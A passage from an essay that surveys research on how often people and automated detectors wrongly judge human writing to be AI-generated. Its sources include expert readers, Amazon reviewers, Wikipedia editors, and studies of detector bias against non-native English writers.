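| Names and titles | 12% | stock names, every specialist a "Dr." |

The weaker readers often looked at the same features as the experts but drew the wrong conclusion. They took any fancy or uncommon word for a sign of AI, as the readers of online profiles had, whereas the experts knew which words models overused. They expected people to make fewer grammatical errors than machines, but the human articles contained more. They also attributed any neutral tone to AI, which produced many false positives because news reporters are supposed to sound neutral.

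The clues that helped the experts most also led to many of their false accusations. Half of their explanations for wrongly flagging a human article mentioned sentence structure, and 31% mentioned vocabulary. Journalists sometimes write several sentences of similar length in a row or use more than one list of three, and some often use the word "crucial".

The experts nearly mistook some human articles for machine writing. *real human detectors verdicts*, an online copy of their comments, covers a New York Times explainer about Parkinson's disease. One reader wrote that the way it quoted university doctors would normally suggest AI, and that it still had "a somewhat AI style", but decided it was human because a passage about welfare money going to the wealthy seemed too dark for a machine. Another was troubled by the neutral tone and the sentence lengths but decided that the article was basically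 human. A third had no doubts, citing missing quotation marks and the lack of a comma before the last item in a list. The newspaper's house style omits that comma, so the same reporting in a publication with a different style guide would have given readers less evidence of a human writer.

Another expert started reading a National Geographic article on pygmy hippos believing it was AI-written, but decided it was human-written after finding typos and spelling mistakes. If a copy editor had corrected those errors, the expert might have wrongly labeled the article as AI-written.

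### Nine languages

All five rounds used English journalism. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* covers nine languages and a wider range of texts, including student essays, peer reviews and tweets. Its 19 annotators were students and researchers in language technology who judged texts in their native languages, and they averaged 87.6% accuracy. In most of the tests, they saw a human text beside a machine text and had to say which was which. Comparing two texts is easier than judging one alone, and every mistake is also a false positive, as in the Turing tests with two witnesses.

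Accuracy varied widely with the material. Annotators were almost always right about Chinese question-and-answer posts and Russian news, but they were right only about half the time about Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and Arabic tweets. A single annotator judged the tweets one at a time, so their false-positive rate can be measured separately. The annotator called 19% of the human tweets in Gulf Arabic machine-made, 31% in Levantine, 46% in Moroccan and 48% in Egyptian. Experience with language models helps little when a text is too short to have many clues.

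The annotators noticed that machine texts lacked concrete detail and cultural nuance, and that human texts varied more in length and mood. They also found that machine texts had bullet points and bold type, while human texts were plain blocks. This difference in formatting may be partly accidental, because collecting and converting the human texts could have stripped their formatting out. A reader who learned this clue from the collection would mistake human writing with bullet points for machine writing.

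The annotators then wrote new instructions telling the models to avoid the faults they had found, and their own average accuracy fell to 72.5%. In Russell and colleagues' study, the individual experts' accuracy fell similarly, from about 95% in the first round to 83% in the last, but the majority vote did not show this decline.

### From the experiment to an accusation

The first-round figures flatter the experts, because four of the five had to score at least 90% on those very articles to get into the study. The later rounds are a fairer test. In those the average expert caught 85.5% of machine articles and wrongly flagged 6.2% of human ones, which is still far better than ordinary readers manage. Six of the ten experienced candidates failed the selection tests, however, so frequent use of language models doesn't by itself make someone an expert. (The short test used unusually hard articles,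 so some of the six might have done well on ordinary ones.)

Half the articles were machine-made. With that mix, about 93% of an average expert's accusations in the later rounds would be right. If only one article in ten were machine-made and the expert judged just as well, that share would fall to about 61%. The majority vote should do much better, but even with no false positives in 150, its true false positive rate could be up to about 2%, which would be too high for a class where hardly anyone cheats.

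The experts also worked under unusually good conditions. They spent six to eight hours on each set of 60 articles and had to justify every verdict in writing. At $2 per reader, a five-person vote costs $10 an article. A court or publisher could afford that in a serious dispute, but a school could not afford it for every essay. No writer suffered when an expert was wrong. A reader who knew that a student could lose a degree over a false accusation might demand more evidence and so miss more machine text.

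### Learning the skill

Feedback can teach readers some of the skill of telling human writing from machine writing. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech readers compared pairs of short passages. Those who were told after each pair whether they were right averaged 65.1% correct and improved as they went on, while those who were not told averaged 55.4%. The feedback group therefore made about a fifth fewer false accusations.

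In the Czech experiment, people who used AI often did no better than people who didn't, which seems to contradict Russell and colleagues. But the Czech passages were about 100 words long, while the English articles were roughly 700, and the Czech participants were asked how often they used language models for any purpose. People who read and correct a model's prose for a living probably learn more about how it writes than people who use it for other things, such as finding recipes.

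Examples seem to teach better than rules. Clark and colleagues (2021) tried three kinds of brief training, and only the one based on examples had a significant effect, according to Milička and colleagues. When Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o their experts' guidebook and asked it to judge the articles, the share of machine articles it caught rose from 71% to 76%, but the share of human articles it wrongly flagged also rose, from 6.7% to 8.7%. A person might make better use of the same advice. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) proposes a detector that explains its verdicts in detail, partly so that users can learn from them, though they would presumably learn its mistakes too.

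The effect of practice without feedback is harder to assess. Loth and colleagues found that readers of news items improved over the first 15 to 20 judgments, and that people who said they were familiar with fake news did better (a correlation of 0.35). But nearly every item in the study was machine-made, so readers could have improved their scores just by answering "machine" more often.

The skill may also go out of date. As a group, Russell and colleagues' experts could still detect text from two models that were new to most of them, but one expert's method failed when o1-pro wrote informally. Neither this study nor the multilingual one tested the models of late 2026, and ordinary readers were already worse at spotting GPT-5 than GPT-4. Someone who has memorised the words typical of one model will need to learn those of the next, and in the meantime may accuse people who use the old ones.

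### Feeling expert

Confidence barely distinguishes good readers from bad ones. In the first round, Russell and colleagues' experts rated their confidence at 4.39 out of 5 on average, while the readers whose accuracy was close to chance rated theirs at 4.03. The experts did become less confident as the task became harder, though. Their average fell to 4.21 for o1-pro, and in the last round they gave 15% of their verdicts the lowest confidence rating.

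Feedback made the Czech readers' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Readers with and without feedback were about equally confident on average, but when they chose the highest confidence rating, those with feedback were usually right, while those without it were right less than half the time. Several readers without feedback were wrong again and again, probably because they had settled on a bad rule and nothing prompted them to drop it.

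Teachers have the same difficulty. Fleckenstein and colleagues (2024), whose study Milička and colleagues summarise, found that both new and experienced teachers overestimated their ability to spot machine-written essays. Experienced teachers did slightly better with good essays but failed with weak ones, apparently because they didn't expect AI to write badly. In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, 28 medical educators correctly identified the source of 2.7 out of 4 reflections on average, compared with 2 expected from guessing. In a test reported in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, seven university instructors were close to chance at telling apart two sets of student questions, one of which was machine-generated.

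*Beyond Detection* (2026) argues from Russell and colleagues' results that recognising AI text should be a core skill for teachers and students. It quotes Craig Meyer, who became suspicious of a piece of writing because its sentences and grammar were "too perfect". Flawless grammar is a valid clue on average, but a teacher who acts on it alone will suspect the most careful students. Teachers are also unlikely to lose the habit through ordinary marking, because they seldom find out for certain who wrote an essay. If an honest student can't prove their innocence, the teacher may count the case as another correct detection.

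## Book reviewers and Wikipedia editors who accuse without being asked

Some Amazon customers write in their reviews that a book is "AI-generated." Unlike readers in experiments, they haven't been asked to look for machine text, and they usually can't find out whether the accusation is true.

Victor Dibia, an independent researcher, measured how often reviewers accuse books of being machine-written in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*. In early 2026 Dibia collected reviews of 78 bestsellers from eight categories on Amazon's US site. Three categories were about AI, two were technical but not about AI, and three were neither. The main analysis used 863 reviews with one to three stars, taken from the top of Amazon's "most helpful" ranking, with extra one-star reviews. The sample therefore shows the criticism shoppers are most likely to see, not what readers generally think.

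GPT-5.2 scored each review from 1 to 10 for how prominently it alleged that AI wrote the book, and was told to ignore whether the book was about AI. A score of 5 or more counted as an accusation. A second model, Grok-4-1, rescored a sample and gave the same score 99% of the time. Dibia also scored 50 reviews without seeing the model's scores, and disagreed with it about only one accusation.

| Category | Low-star reviews | Scored as accusations | Share |
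|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 37 | 13 | 35.1% |
| Gardening | 141 | 8 | 5.7% |
| Computer security | 111 | 6 | 5.4% |
| AI and semantics | 131 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Machine theory | 99 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Motivational self-help | 110 | 2 | 1.8% |
| Programming languages | 104 | 1 | 1.0% |
| American history | 130 | 1 | 0.8% |
| All | 863 | 38 | 4.4% |

On a closer reading, neither of the two self-help reviews mentioned AI authorship. The writer of one, from November 2018, doubted that the named author had written the book, which at that time meant suspecting a human ghostwriter. Self-help therefore had no accusations of AI authorship, although Dibia says suspicion appears in every category. The 35.1% figure is also fragile, because all 13 accusations concern three books, and nine of them are about *The ChatGPT Millionaire*. Dibia makes no claim about whether a machine wrote any of these books.

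Of the 36 real accusations, 8 relied mainly on prose style, such as em dashes or repetitive structure, and 7 on shallow content. Another 7 gave no evidence. Four cited bad writing, including poor grammar. The expert readers of news articles, by contrast, had treated flawless grammar as the sign of a machine. Two accusations cited factual errors, and one reviewer thought the book didn't sound like its author. Only 7 relied mainly on something more specific than the quality of the book: 4 pointed to visible AI output, such as strange images, and 3 were based on doubts that the author existed.

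### Books older than ChatGPT

Two of the accusations must be false, because the books came out years before ChatGPT, when no language model could have written either. In 2024 a reviewer wrote of a 2018 book that "most of this book is either AI generated". In 2025 another reviewer called a 2019 machine-learning textbook a waste of money and said its simple explanations "read like copied from ChatGPT".

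These reviewers can't have recognised a machine's work. They had found a book thin or formulaic, and "AI-generated" was the available way to say so. The complaint about the textbook may not have been literal, since someone who knew the book's age could still say it read like ChatGPT. The reviewer of November 2018 had a similar doubt about a book but could not yet blame a chatbot. Another reviewer, disappointed by a guide to a computer-security exam, suggested AI as one possible explanation, along with poor editing and an author writing in a second language. Shoppers who see "AI-generated" in a review may therefore be reading a judgment of the book's quality, even though it looks like a claim about how the book was written.

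Two cases show that reviewers make false accusations, but not how often. Dibia's counts imply that 223 of the low-star reviews were of books published before 2023, so the two false accusations make up just under 1% of them. The rate among recent reviews of these books must be higher, because some of the 223 reviews are older than ChatGPT. The two cases also don't show how many of the other 34 accusations are false, because a publication date can clear an old book but not a dull one that a person wrote in 2024.

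### One accuser or several

Dibia distinguishes "ambient" suspicion, where a lone reviewer uses "AI-generated" as a general criticism, from "corroborated" suspicion, where several reviewers of the same book make the accusation and cite concrete evidence. Eight books drew at least two accusations. For four of these, reviewers also pointed to traces of how someone had produced the book. One reviewer of a herbal guide wrote that its author didn't exist and that it had photographs of the wrong plants. In a colouring book, a reviewer mistook a small figure on a tree stump for a carrot because leaves were growing out of its head. (Odd pictures are better evidence about who drew a book than about who wrote it.)

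Agreement between reviewers is weaker evidence when they cite no concrete traces of machine writing. One computer-security exam guide from an established publisher drew four accusations, none of which cited such a trace. Guides of this kind follow the exam's official list of topics, so they are formulaic whoever writes them, and several readers can mistake that quality for a sign of machine writing. Reviewers can also read one another's comments before writing their own.

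Dibia suggests that a bookseller could combine the two tests by acting only when several reviewers agree and cite production evidence. That rule would have picked out four of the 78 books and ignored the accusations against the two old ones. The accusations seem to have little effect on sales. The accused books ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than the others, and *The ChatGPT Millionaire* averaged 4.1 stars, though the sample excludes any books that suspicion kept off the lists.

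### Whether reviewers suspect the right books

Reviewers may accuse books about generative AI of being machine-written more often simply because more of them are. In Dibia's sample, self-published books drew more suspicion than books from established publishers, and the generative AI category had the highest proportion of self-published titles.

Machine text is common in self-publishing. For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over the full text of 14,419 novels on sale at Amazon, nearly all self-published. The detector found no AI text in 62.9% of them, but in 20% it classified more than a quarter of the text as AI. None of the books disclosed whether they contained any. Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are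 Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The study it summarizes, Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), estimates that more than half of the releases in 2025 contained AI text.

At that base rate, someone who accused new e-books at random of containing some AI text would be right about half the time. The rate is probably lower for bestsellers. Among the 5% of novels that sold best at launch, Chakrabarty and colleagues found substantial AI text in only 10%.

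Readers' lists of suspected books also fit the base-rate explanation. In an earlier version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel counted the books that users of Goodreads, a book-review site, had listed as "AI slop". The release dates of those books followed the influx of new titles. This is some evidence that the users were often right, although they had little reason to look for AI in older books.

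Dibia thinks that a book's subject matters too, because reading about AI may bring AI to mind as an explanation for bad writing. Among reviewers who complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI if the book was in an AI category, compared with 4.4% in the non-technical categories. But this comparison doesn't control for how often the books were machine-written. If shallow books about AI are more often machine-written than shallow non-technical books, accurate reviewers would produce the same figures. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving readers equally shallow human-written texts on different subjects.

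### How Wikipedia editors justify a tag

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have to justify their suspicions to one another. An editor who thinks an article contains AI-generated text can add a tag, which displays a warning banner and has an optional space for a reason. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) collected all 11,882 of these tags from October 2024 to September 2026, of which 6,046 came with a reason. The tags came from 797 editors, but three editors placed about 70% of them, so the figures largely reflect the habits of a few people. The study also collected 74 surveys from high school and university students in Vermont, some of whom answered twice.

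They sorted the editors' reasons into five groups.

| Kind of evidence | Examples |
|---|---|
| Features of the text | too many dashes, words that chatbots favour, formatting that Wikipedia doesn't use |
| Content | exaggerated praise, invented citations, leftover remarks from a chatbot |
| The author | a new account, very rapid edits, a history of using AI |
| General impression | "AI-esque", "feels like AI writing" |
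| Outside authority | a link to a list of signs or to a noticeboard, a detector's score |

Some of this evidence is much better than the rest. If a chatbot's remark to its user is still in the article, someone almost certainly pasted it in. "AI-esque" is circular, since it means only that the article looks machine-written because it looks machine-written. Morgenstern and colleagues also class "etc", which appeared in 34% of the reasons, as circular, because whoever writes it assumes that everyone already knows the remaining signs.

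Editors gave less detail over time, and the median number of features they named in a written reason fell from five in January 2026 to two by August. From July onwards, in more than half of each month's reasons, they cited a noticeboard where editors coordinate the clean-up of AI text, often giving only a link. This can be sensible if somebody has set out the evidence there, but readers can't check the reason from the tag alone, and one mistake on the noticeboard can spread to many articles. The same applies to the 22% of reasons in which editors cited a particular user's pattern of AI use. If the original suspicion was wrong, the user's other articles come under suspicion too.

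Wikipedia's guide to the signs of AI writing was the most common citation, in 40% of the reasons given. FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes the guide's warning that not all text with these signs is AI-generated, because the models learned partly from Wikipedia's editors.

The students associated AI with neutral, unemotional prose, while the editors suspected nearly the opposite, prose that was promotional or "too enthusiastic". The students also disagreed about whether AI writing was flowery or plain, and one attributed both extremely formal grammar and many grammatical errors to it. The editors' reasons for suspicion included both missing sources and too much attribution, and both grammatical errors and writing that seemed too sophisticated. These reasons concerned different articles, so they may all have been correct, but most ways of writing would fit at least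 one of them.

Morgenstern and colleagues explain the pattern by context. People suspect writing that doesn't suit its setting, such as a detached reply between friends or an enthusiastic encyclopedia article. Chatbots may well make both mistakes, but people make them too. A newcomer to Wikipedia, for example, might break its neutrality rule by writing a glowing article about a local museum. The researchers did not check whether the tags were correct, so no false-positive rate can be calculated from their study.

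### "AI could have written this" as an insult

The students also read a short exchange about whether it is ever acceptable to "ghost" someone (cut off contact without explanation). One person says never, the other replies that it depends on the circumstances, and the first answers, "this feels very chatgpt". Some students thought dashes or sentence structure had prompted the remark. Others thought it was meant to dismiss the reply without arguing against it.

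Sarkar (2025) argues in *AI Could Have Written This* that such remarks can be class-based insults. The paper classifies them by whether AI use is confirmed, unconfirmed or ruled out, and by whether the critic attacks the person or the work. When AI use is ruled out, comparing the person to a machine is a "slur" and comparing their work to a machine's is "disparagement". The complaint about the 2019 textbook comes close to disparagement, whatever the reviewer believed about the book's origin.

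Sarkar argues that professionals such as lawyers, researchers and writers have a motive to treat AI use as a mark of inferiority. They owe part of their income and standing to skills that take years of education to acquire, and AI lets people without that education do some of the same work competently. Stigmatizing AI use helps to keep these newcomers out, a practice sociologists call "boundary work". Sarkar accepts that common objections to AI, such as its errors and its effect on jobs, may be valid, but thinks they can hide this motive even from the people who raise them.

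Sarkar cites an experiment by Kadoma and colleagues in which participants suspected AI use more often when a freelancer's profile suggested an East Asian identity than a white American one, and were less likely to hire freelancers they suspected. The experiment is good evidence of harm, but it concerns ethnicity and doesn't show professionals defending their class. The theory also fits Amazon's reviewers poorly, since customers who have paid for a thin book have a simpler reason to complain.

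Sarkar's further claim that suspicion "can only be prejudice", because people are poor at recognising machine text, goes too far. Sarkar concedes that expert users may recognise it, but predicts that bias will still dominate. Even an unskilled reader can notice an invented citation. According to an essay from the Stanford Humanities Center, suspicion is reasonable now that producing text takes less effort than reading it. Sarkar also acknowledges that people could use the charge of classism to dismiss fair criticism of AI.

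Even reasonable suspicion can fall on the wrong person. Jenny Campbell, who is deaf and relied on writing to express herself as a child, described her experience in WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*. She answered a mental health question on Reddit with about three careful paragraphs that began and ended with encouragement, and another user accused her of being AI. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of 51 Reddit communities, reports that machine text was more common in communities offering social support and had a distinctively warm tone, so the accuser may have relied on a clue that is right on average. Over five months, Campbell defended herself against about a dozen such accusations, few of which came with reasons. She faced no formal penalty, but she has stopped using em dashes and now makes deliberate mistakes in her writing.

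## Essays by non-native writers that early detectors flagged

Like most accusers on Reddit, early detectors gave little explanation for their verdicts, but anyone can study a detector's mistakes by running it on texts of known origin. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) did so in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. They took 91 essays from a Chinese education forum, all written in 2020 or earlier for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. For comparison, they used 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14. They ran both sets through seven popular detectors, including GPTZero, Originality.AI and an older OpenAI program for recognising GPT-2's output.

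On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them. If the detectors' mistakes had been independent, all seven would have flagged about three of the essays at most, so the mistakes must have had a common cause. Voting had protected writers from the expert readers' individual mistakes, but a teacher who waited for all seven detectors to agree would still have accused about one TOEFL writer in five.

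Liang and colleagues then had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's, and simplify the vocabulary of the American pupils' essays to sound like a non-native speaker's.

| Essays | Average share flagged |
|---|---|
| TOEFL, original | 61.3% |
| TOEFL, vocabulary enriched by ChatGPT | 11.6% |
| American pupils, original | 5% |
| American pupils, vocabulary simplified by ChatGPT | 57% |

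The detectors flagged the TOEFL essays far less often once an AI really had worked on them.

### Why predictable English looked machine-made

Machine prose usually has lower perplexity than human prose, so a developer can set a threshold between the two. But where the threshold belongs depends on whose writing represents human prose. People writing in a second language often have a smaller vocabulary and keep to constructions they are sure of, which makes their next word easier to predict, so their essays can fall on the machine side of a threshold that suits native speakers. Schnell points out that the detectors were tracking a real statistical property that has more than one cause.

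The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays. Enriching the vocabulary raised perplexity, and simplifying it lowered perplexity. Liang and colleagues also examined the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference whose deadlines fell before ChatGPT's release. Those by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even after adjustment for review scores.

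Later measurements of the same essays suggest how much perplexity can explain. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) used a newer model and reported entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. The TOEFL essays averaged 2.50 (standard deviation 0.39) and the American essays 2.99 (standard deviation 0.44), which correspond to perplexities of roughly 12 and 20.

Suppose a detector used entropy alone, and entropy followed a bell curve in each group. To flag 5% of the American essays, it would need a threshold of

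2.99 − 1.645 × 0.44 ≈ 2.27.

That cutoff is about 0.6 standard deviations below the TOEFL average, so the detector would flag about 27% of the TOEFL essays. Predictability alone can therefore produce a large gap, but this one is less than half as large as the gap Liang and colleagues found. Most of their seven detectors relied on GPT-2, which may separate the groups more sharply, but other features of the essays probably mattered too. The ChatGPT rewrites don't show whether they did, because rewriting may have changed more than perplexity.

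### OpenAI withdraws its classifier

In January 2023, OpenAI released a newer classifier that was not among the seven detectors. OpenAI reported that it caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If one essay in ten were machine-written, about three in four of the essays it flagged would be human-written.

*AI for scientific integrity* describes a 2023 test on answers to questions from 32 university courses, in which OpenAI's classifier missed 49% of ChatGPT's answers and GPTZero missed 32%. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy.

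### A small sample and an uneven comparison

Liang and colleagues call their work a pilot study and acknowledge its small samples. The journal's publisher calls it an opinion paper in a press release carried by Scimex, *GPT detectors can be biased against non-native English writers*. Chance can't explain the result, because the margin of error with 91 essays is at most about ten percentage points. The more serious problem is that all the TOEFL essays came from one forum and one exam, so they are weak evidence about other writing, such as a Brazilian engineer's reports.

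The comparison group is also a problem, because TOEFL candidates are generally older than eighth-graders and were answering different questions. In the Czech essays that Al Ali and colleagues studied, native speakers aged 16 to 18 had an average entropy of 2.85, against 3.19 for a broader group of native schoolchildren. That difference is about two thirds as large as the one between the TOEFL and American essays, although it rests on only 29 essays by the older pupils. Age and schooling may therefore explain part of what looks like an effect of language background. On the other hand, Liang and colleagues report that the detectors made almost no mistakes on real American college admission essays, whose writers would have been closer in age to the TOEFL candidates. (Those essays came from advice websites, so they were hardly typical either.)

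The writing task can affect a detector's score. For *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) had four language models write Russian texts on the same 45 tasks under different instructions, then scored the texts with four detection methods. Changing the instructions shifted the scores under every method, in one direction for three methods and in the other for the fourth, even though the same model had written both texts in each pair. People's scores may also depend on whether they are answering an exam question or writing freely, whatever their first language.

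### Detectors built for one exam

ETS, which runs the TOEFL, also runs the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. In 2024 a team there led by Yang Jiang trained detectors on a large collection of GRE essays, using perplexity and other features of the language. Jiang describes the detectors' accuracy as close to 100%. According to Schnell, the team found no evidence that they disadvantaged non-native English writers.

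Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, says the TOEFL result came from a small dataset and contributed to calls for banning detectors. Hao, who co-authored the GRE study, compares such a ban to banning cars because of accidents. ETS has an interest in detection working, but its finding doesn't contradict Liang and colleagues' result.

Liang and colleagues tested ready-made detectors on essays that may have differed from those the makers used to set the thresholds. The ETS team trained and tested its detectors on essays from the same exam, so the detectors could learn what second-language GRE essays look like. The exam also made the task easier because every candidate answered known questions in a fixed time and ETS had a large supply of genuine answers. A teacher who pastes coursework into a public detector has none of these advantages.

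To flag only 5% of the TOEFL essays, a cruder detector using only entropy would have to lower its threshold from 2.27 to about 1.86, and would then miss more machine text. A detector with other useful features can still catch some of that text. Perplexity can therefore be part of a fair detector, provided that the detector doesn't depend on it too heavily and its makers check the threshold on writing by the people whose work will be tested.

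### Newer detectors and other languages

Al Ali and colleagues also ran Liang and colleagues' essays through Plagramme, a commercial detector available in 2025. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The TOEFL rate is much lower than the 2023 average, but it is still more than one in five. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with entropy, so low perplexity doesn't seem to explain these mistakes. Liang and colleagues published their data in 2023, so detector makers can now train on these essays, which makes good results on them weaker evidence of accuracy than they once were.

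In the Czech essays, by contrast, non-native speakers' writing had higher entropy than native schoolchildren's, averaging 3.48 against 3.19. A small vocabulary makes a text more predictable to the model, but misspelt or wrongly inflected words make it less predictable. Czech words change their endings often, so learners have many chances to make such mistakes. Plagramme flagged 2% of the non-native essays and 1% of the native ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

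One of the detectors that Al Ali and colleagues trained themselves at first seemed biased against non-native writers, flagging 48% of their essays and 28% of those by native schoolchildren. But the children's files contained a special kind of space character that the detector apparently associated with human writing. With ordinary spaces in those files, it flagged 58% of the children's essays, so the apparent bias came from a difference in how the two sets of files were prepared.

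Researchers disagree about how much detectors still rely on perplexity. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that trained detectors mostly respond to how typical a text is, much as perplexity-based ones do. Al Ali and colleagues found only weak correlations between entropy and the scores of the detectors they tested. Both could be right, since typicality may be broader than entropy.

The bias persists in English. Kirichenko cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which 16 detection systems labelled English learners' essays as machine-made more often than other essays.

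How often human writing is flagged can depend heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on English texts that non-native writers had sent to Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers. Of these texts, 104,752 dated from 2018 to 2022 and are very unlikely to be machine-written. Four detectors flagged about 2% of them or less, while five flagged more than 90%.

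The highest rates are partly a result of the method. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the threshold for all of them. A detector that flags nearly everything at that threshold might work well at another. The study also included no commercial detectors and no native writers for comparison. It shows that some detectors, as configured in the study, are unusable on this kind of writing, but it does not show that they treat non-native writers worse than native ones.

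Each text also had a second version, corrected by a professional editor. The detector MAGE flagged fewer than half as many edited texts as originals, but another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, flagged just over 30% of the edited texts, up from about 25% of the originals. Researchers who pay for help with their English may therefore lower their chance of being flagged by one detector and raise it with another.

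Detectors trained on one language can also wrongly flag native writers of another. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested five public English-trained detectors on Kazakh passages written before ChatGPT. One flagged 81.4% of the human passages, and another flagged 79.6% of the student reports and essays. A third flagged no passages, human or machine. If 5% of submissions were machine-written, 97% of the first detector's flags would be on human writing.

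Ozaman then built a detector for Kazakh, which flagged 0.9% of the human passages and caught 85.2% of the machine texts from models whose output it had trained on. Those results are somewhat inflated, because Ozaman had seen test results before choosing the final design. Even so, training on Kazakh and setting the threshold with Kazakh writing removed most of the false positives.

### Posts from autism forums

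Some autistic writers suspect that detectors flag their writing unusually often, perhaps because it is formal or repetitive. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested this with about 60,000 Reddit posts. They didn't know who was autistic, so they compared posts from 13 forums for autistic people with posts from 12 general forums where people told similar personal stories. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. It flagged short posts more often, and posts from the autism forums tended to be shorter, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on posts cut to exactly 300 words. The detector then flagged 1.7% of posts from the autism forums and 1.2% of the others.

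A difference of five posts in a thousand is small, and the posts' subject matter could explain it. Low perplexity probably doesn't explain it, because the posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity on average. The detector was OpenAI's 2019 program, built to recognise GPT-2. The result is a reason to test current detectors on autistic people's writing, but it doesn't show how they would perform.

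A version of the same OpenAI program flagged about 12% of Ozaman's human passages and 93% of Park and colleagues' texts from before ChatGPT. The research teams may have set it up differently, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a detector's false-positive rate on one kind of writing is a poor guide to how it will behave on another.

### When writers polish their English with AI

Liang and colleagues noted in 2023 that non-native writers might need to use AI to keep detectors from flagging their writing as AI-generated, but that would be bad advice now. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran GPTZero and a recent version of Pangram on 306 abstracts of research papers from 2013 to 2015. Neither detector flagged any of the originals. After a Gemini model revised the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%.

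*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* also found that polishing human-written abstracts with AI raised their detector scores by an amount that depended on the model used. GPTZero gave abstracts polished by Gemini an average AI probability of 55.5%, compared with 19.8% for those polished by ChatGPT.

A model did reword these texts, so the flags are not false positives in the ordinary sense. Karr and colleagues asked it to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes further than correcting grammar. But a university may allow students to polish their English this way, and a flag doesn't show whether the model supplied only the wording or the ideas too. Karr and colleagues argue that English learners are especially at risk. This is plausible if learners use such help more often, but the study didn't compare groups of writers.

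### What became of the 61% figure

The TOEFL study still shapes how people describe detectors, though they sometimes misreport its numbers. In the study, 98% of the essays were flagged by at least one of the seven detectors. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) says that a single detector flagged nearly 98%, and it treats the result as evidence about current tools.

A systematic review, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, reports a median false-positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers across six experiments, compared with 3.2% for native speakers. It concludes from this that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to face a false accusation on a single submission. That ratio can't apply to every student, because the risk depends on which detector the school uses and whether the teacher turns a flag into an accusation.

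The 61% figure does not describe today's best detectors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT and found very low false-positive rates. A low overall rate also limits how high the rate can be for any sizeable group. For example, if non-native speakers wrote a tenth of the essays and a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of all the essays, it could have flagged at most 1% of theirs.

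If even 30 of the 306 older abstracts were by non-native writers, a detector with a 61% false-positive rate for that group would almost certainly have flagged some, yet Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. But published abstracts are more polished than most students' essays, so students who are still learning English could still face a smaller disadvantage.

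## Current detectors tested on text known to be human

Those abstracts from 2013 to 2015 make a fair test because they predate ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November 2022. To measure a false-positive rate, researchers need texts that people certainly wrote, and a text's date is better evidence of that than the word of a writer who has something to lose. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could produce passable paragraphs before ChatGPT, but few people used them, so a detector that calls a text from 2021 or earlier machine-made is almost certainly wrong.

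Error rates measured on old text may still understate how often detectors mistake human writing for machine writing. Developers train detectors on old text too, so a detector's training data may include some of the test texts, labelled as human. Old text also can't show how well a detector works on current human writing if people's writing habits have changed.

### Four detectors and a cap on false positives

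Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four language models wrote counterparts of similar length. Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflicts of interest, then tested three commercial detectors and a free one, OpenAI's old program for recognising GPT-2's output.

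Each detector gives a score, which Jabarian and Imas put on a scale from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human texts, Originality.ai about 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. The free detector flagged 95%, and still flagged 90% at a threshold of 0.9.

A score of 0.5 means different things in different products, so Jabarian and Imas also compare the detectors under a "policy cap". A school or publisher decides what share of human texts it is willing to flag by mistake, such as 0.5%. It then sets each detector's threshold to stay within that cap and compares how much machine text each one misses. The ranges below cover the four language models.

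| Detector | Machine texts missed, cap of 0.5% | Machine texts missed, cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | over 99% | over 99% |

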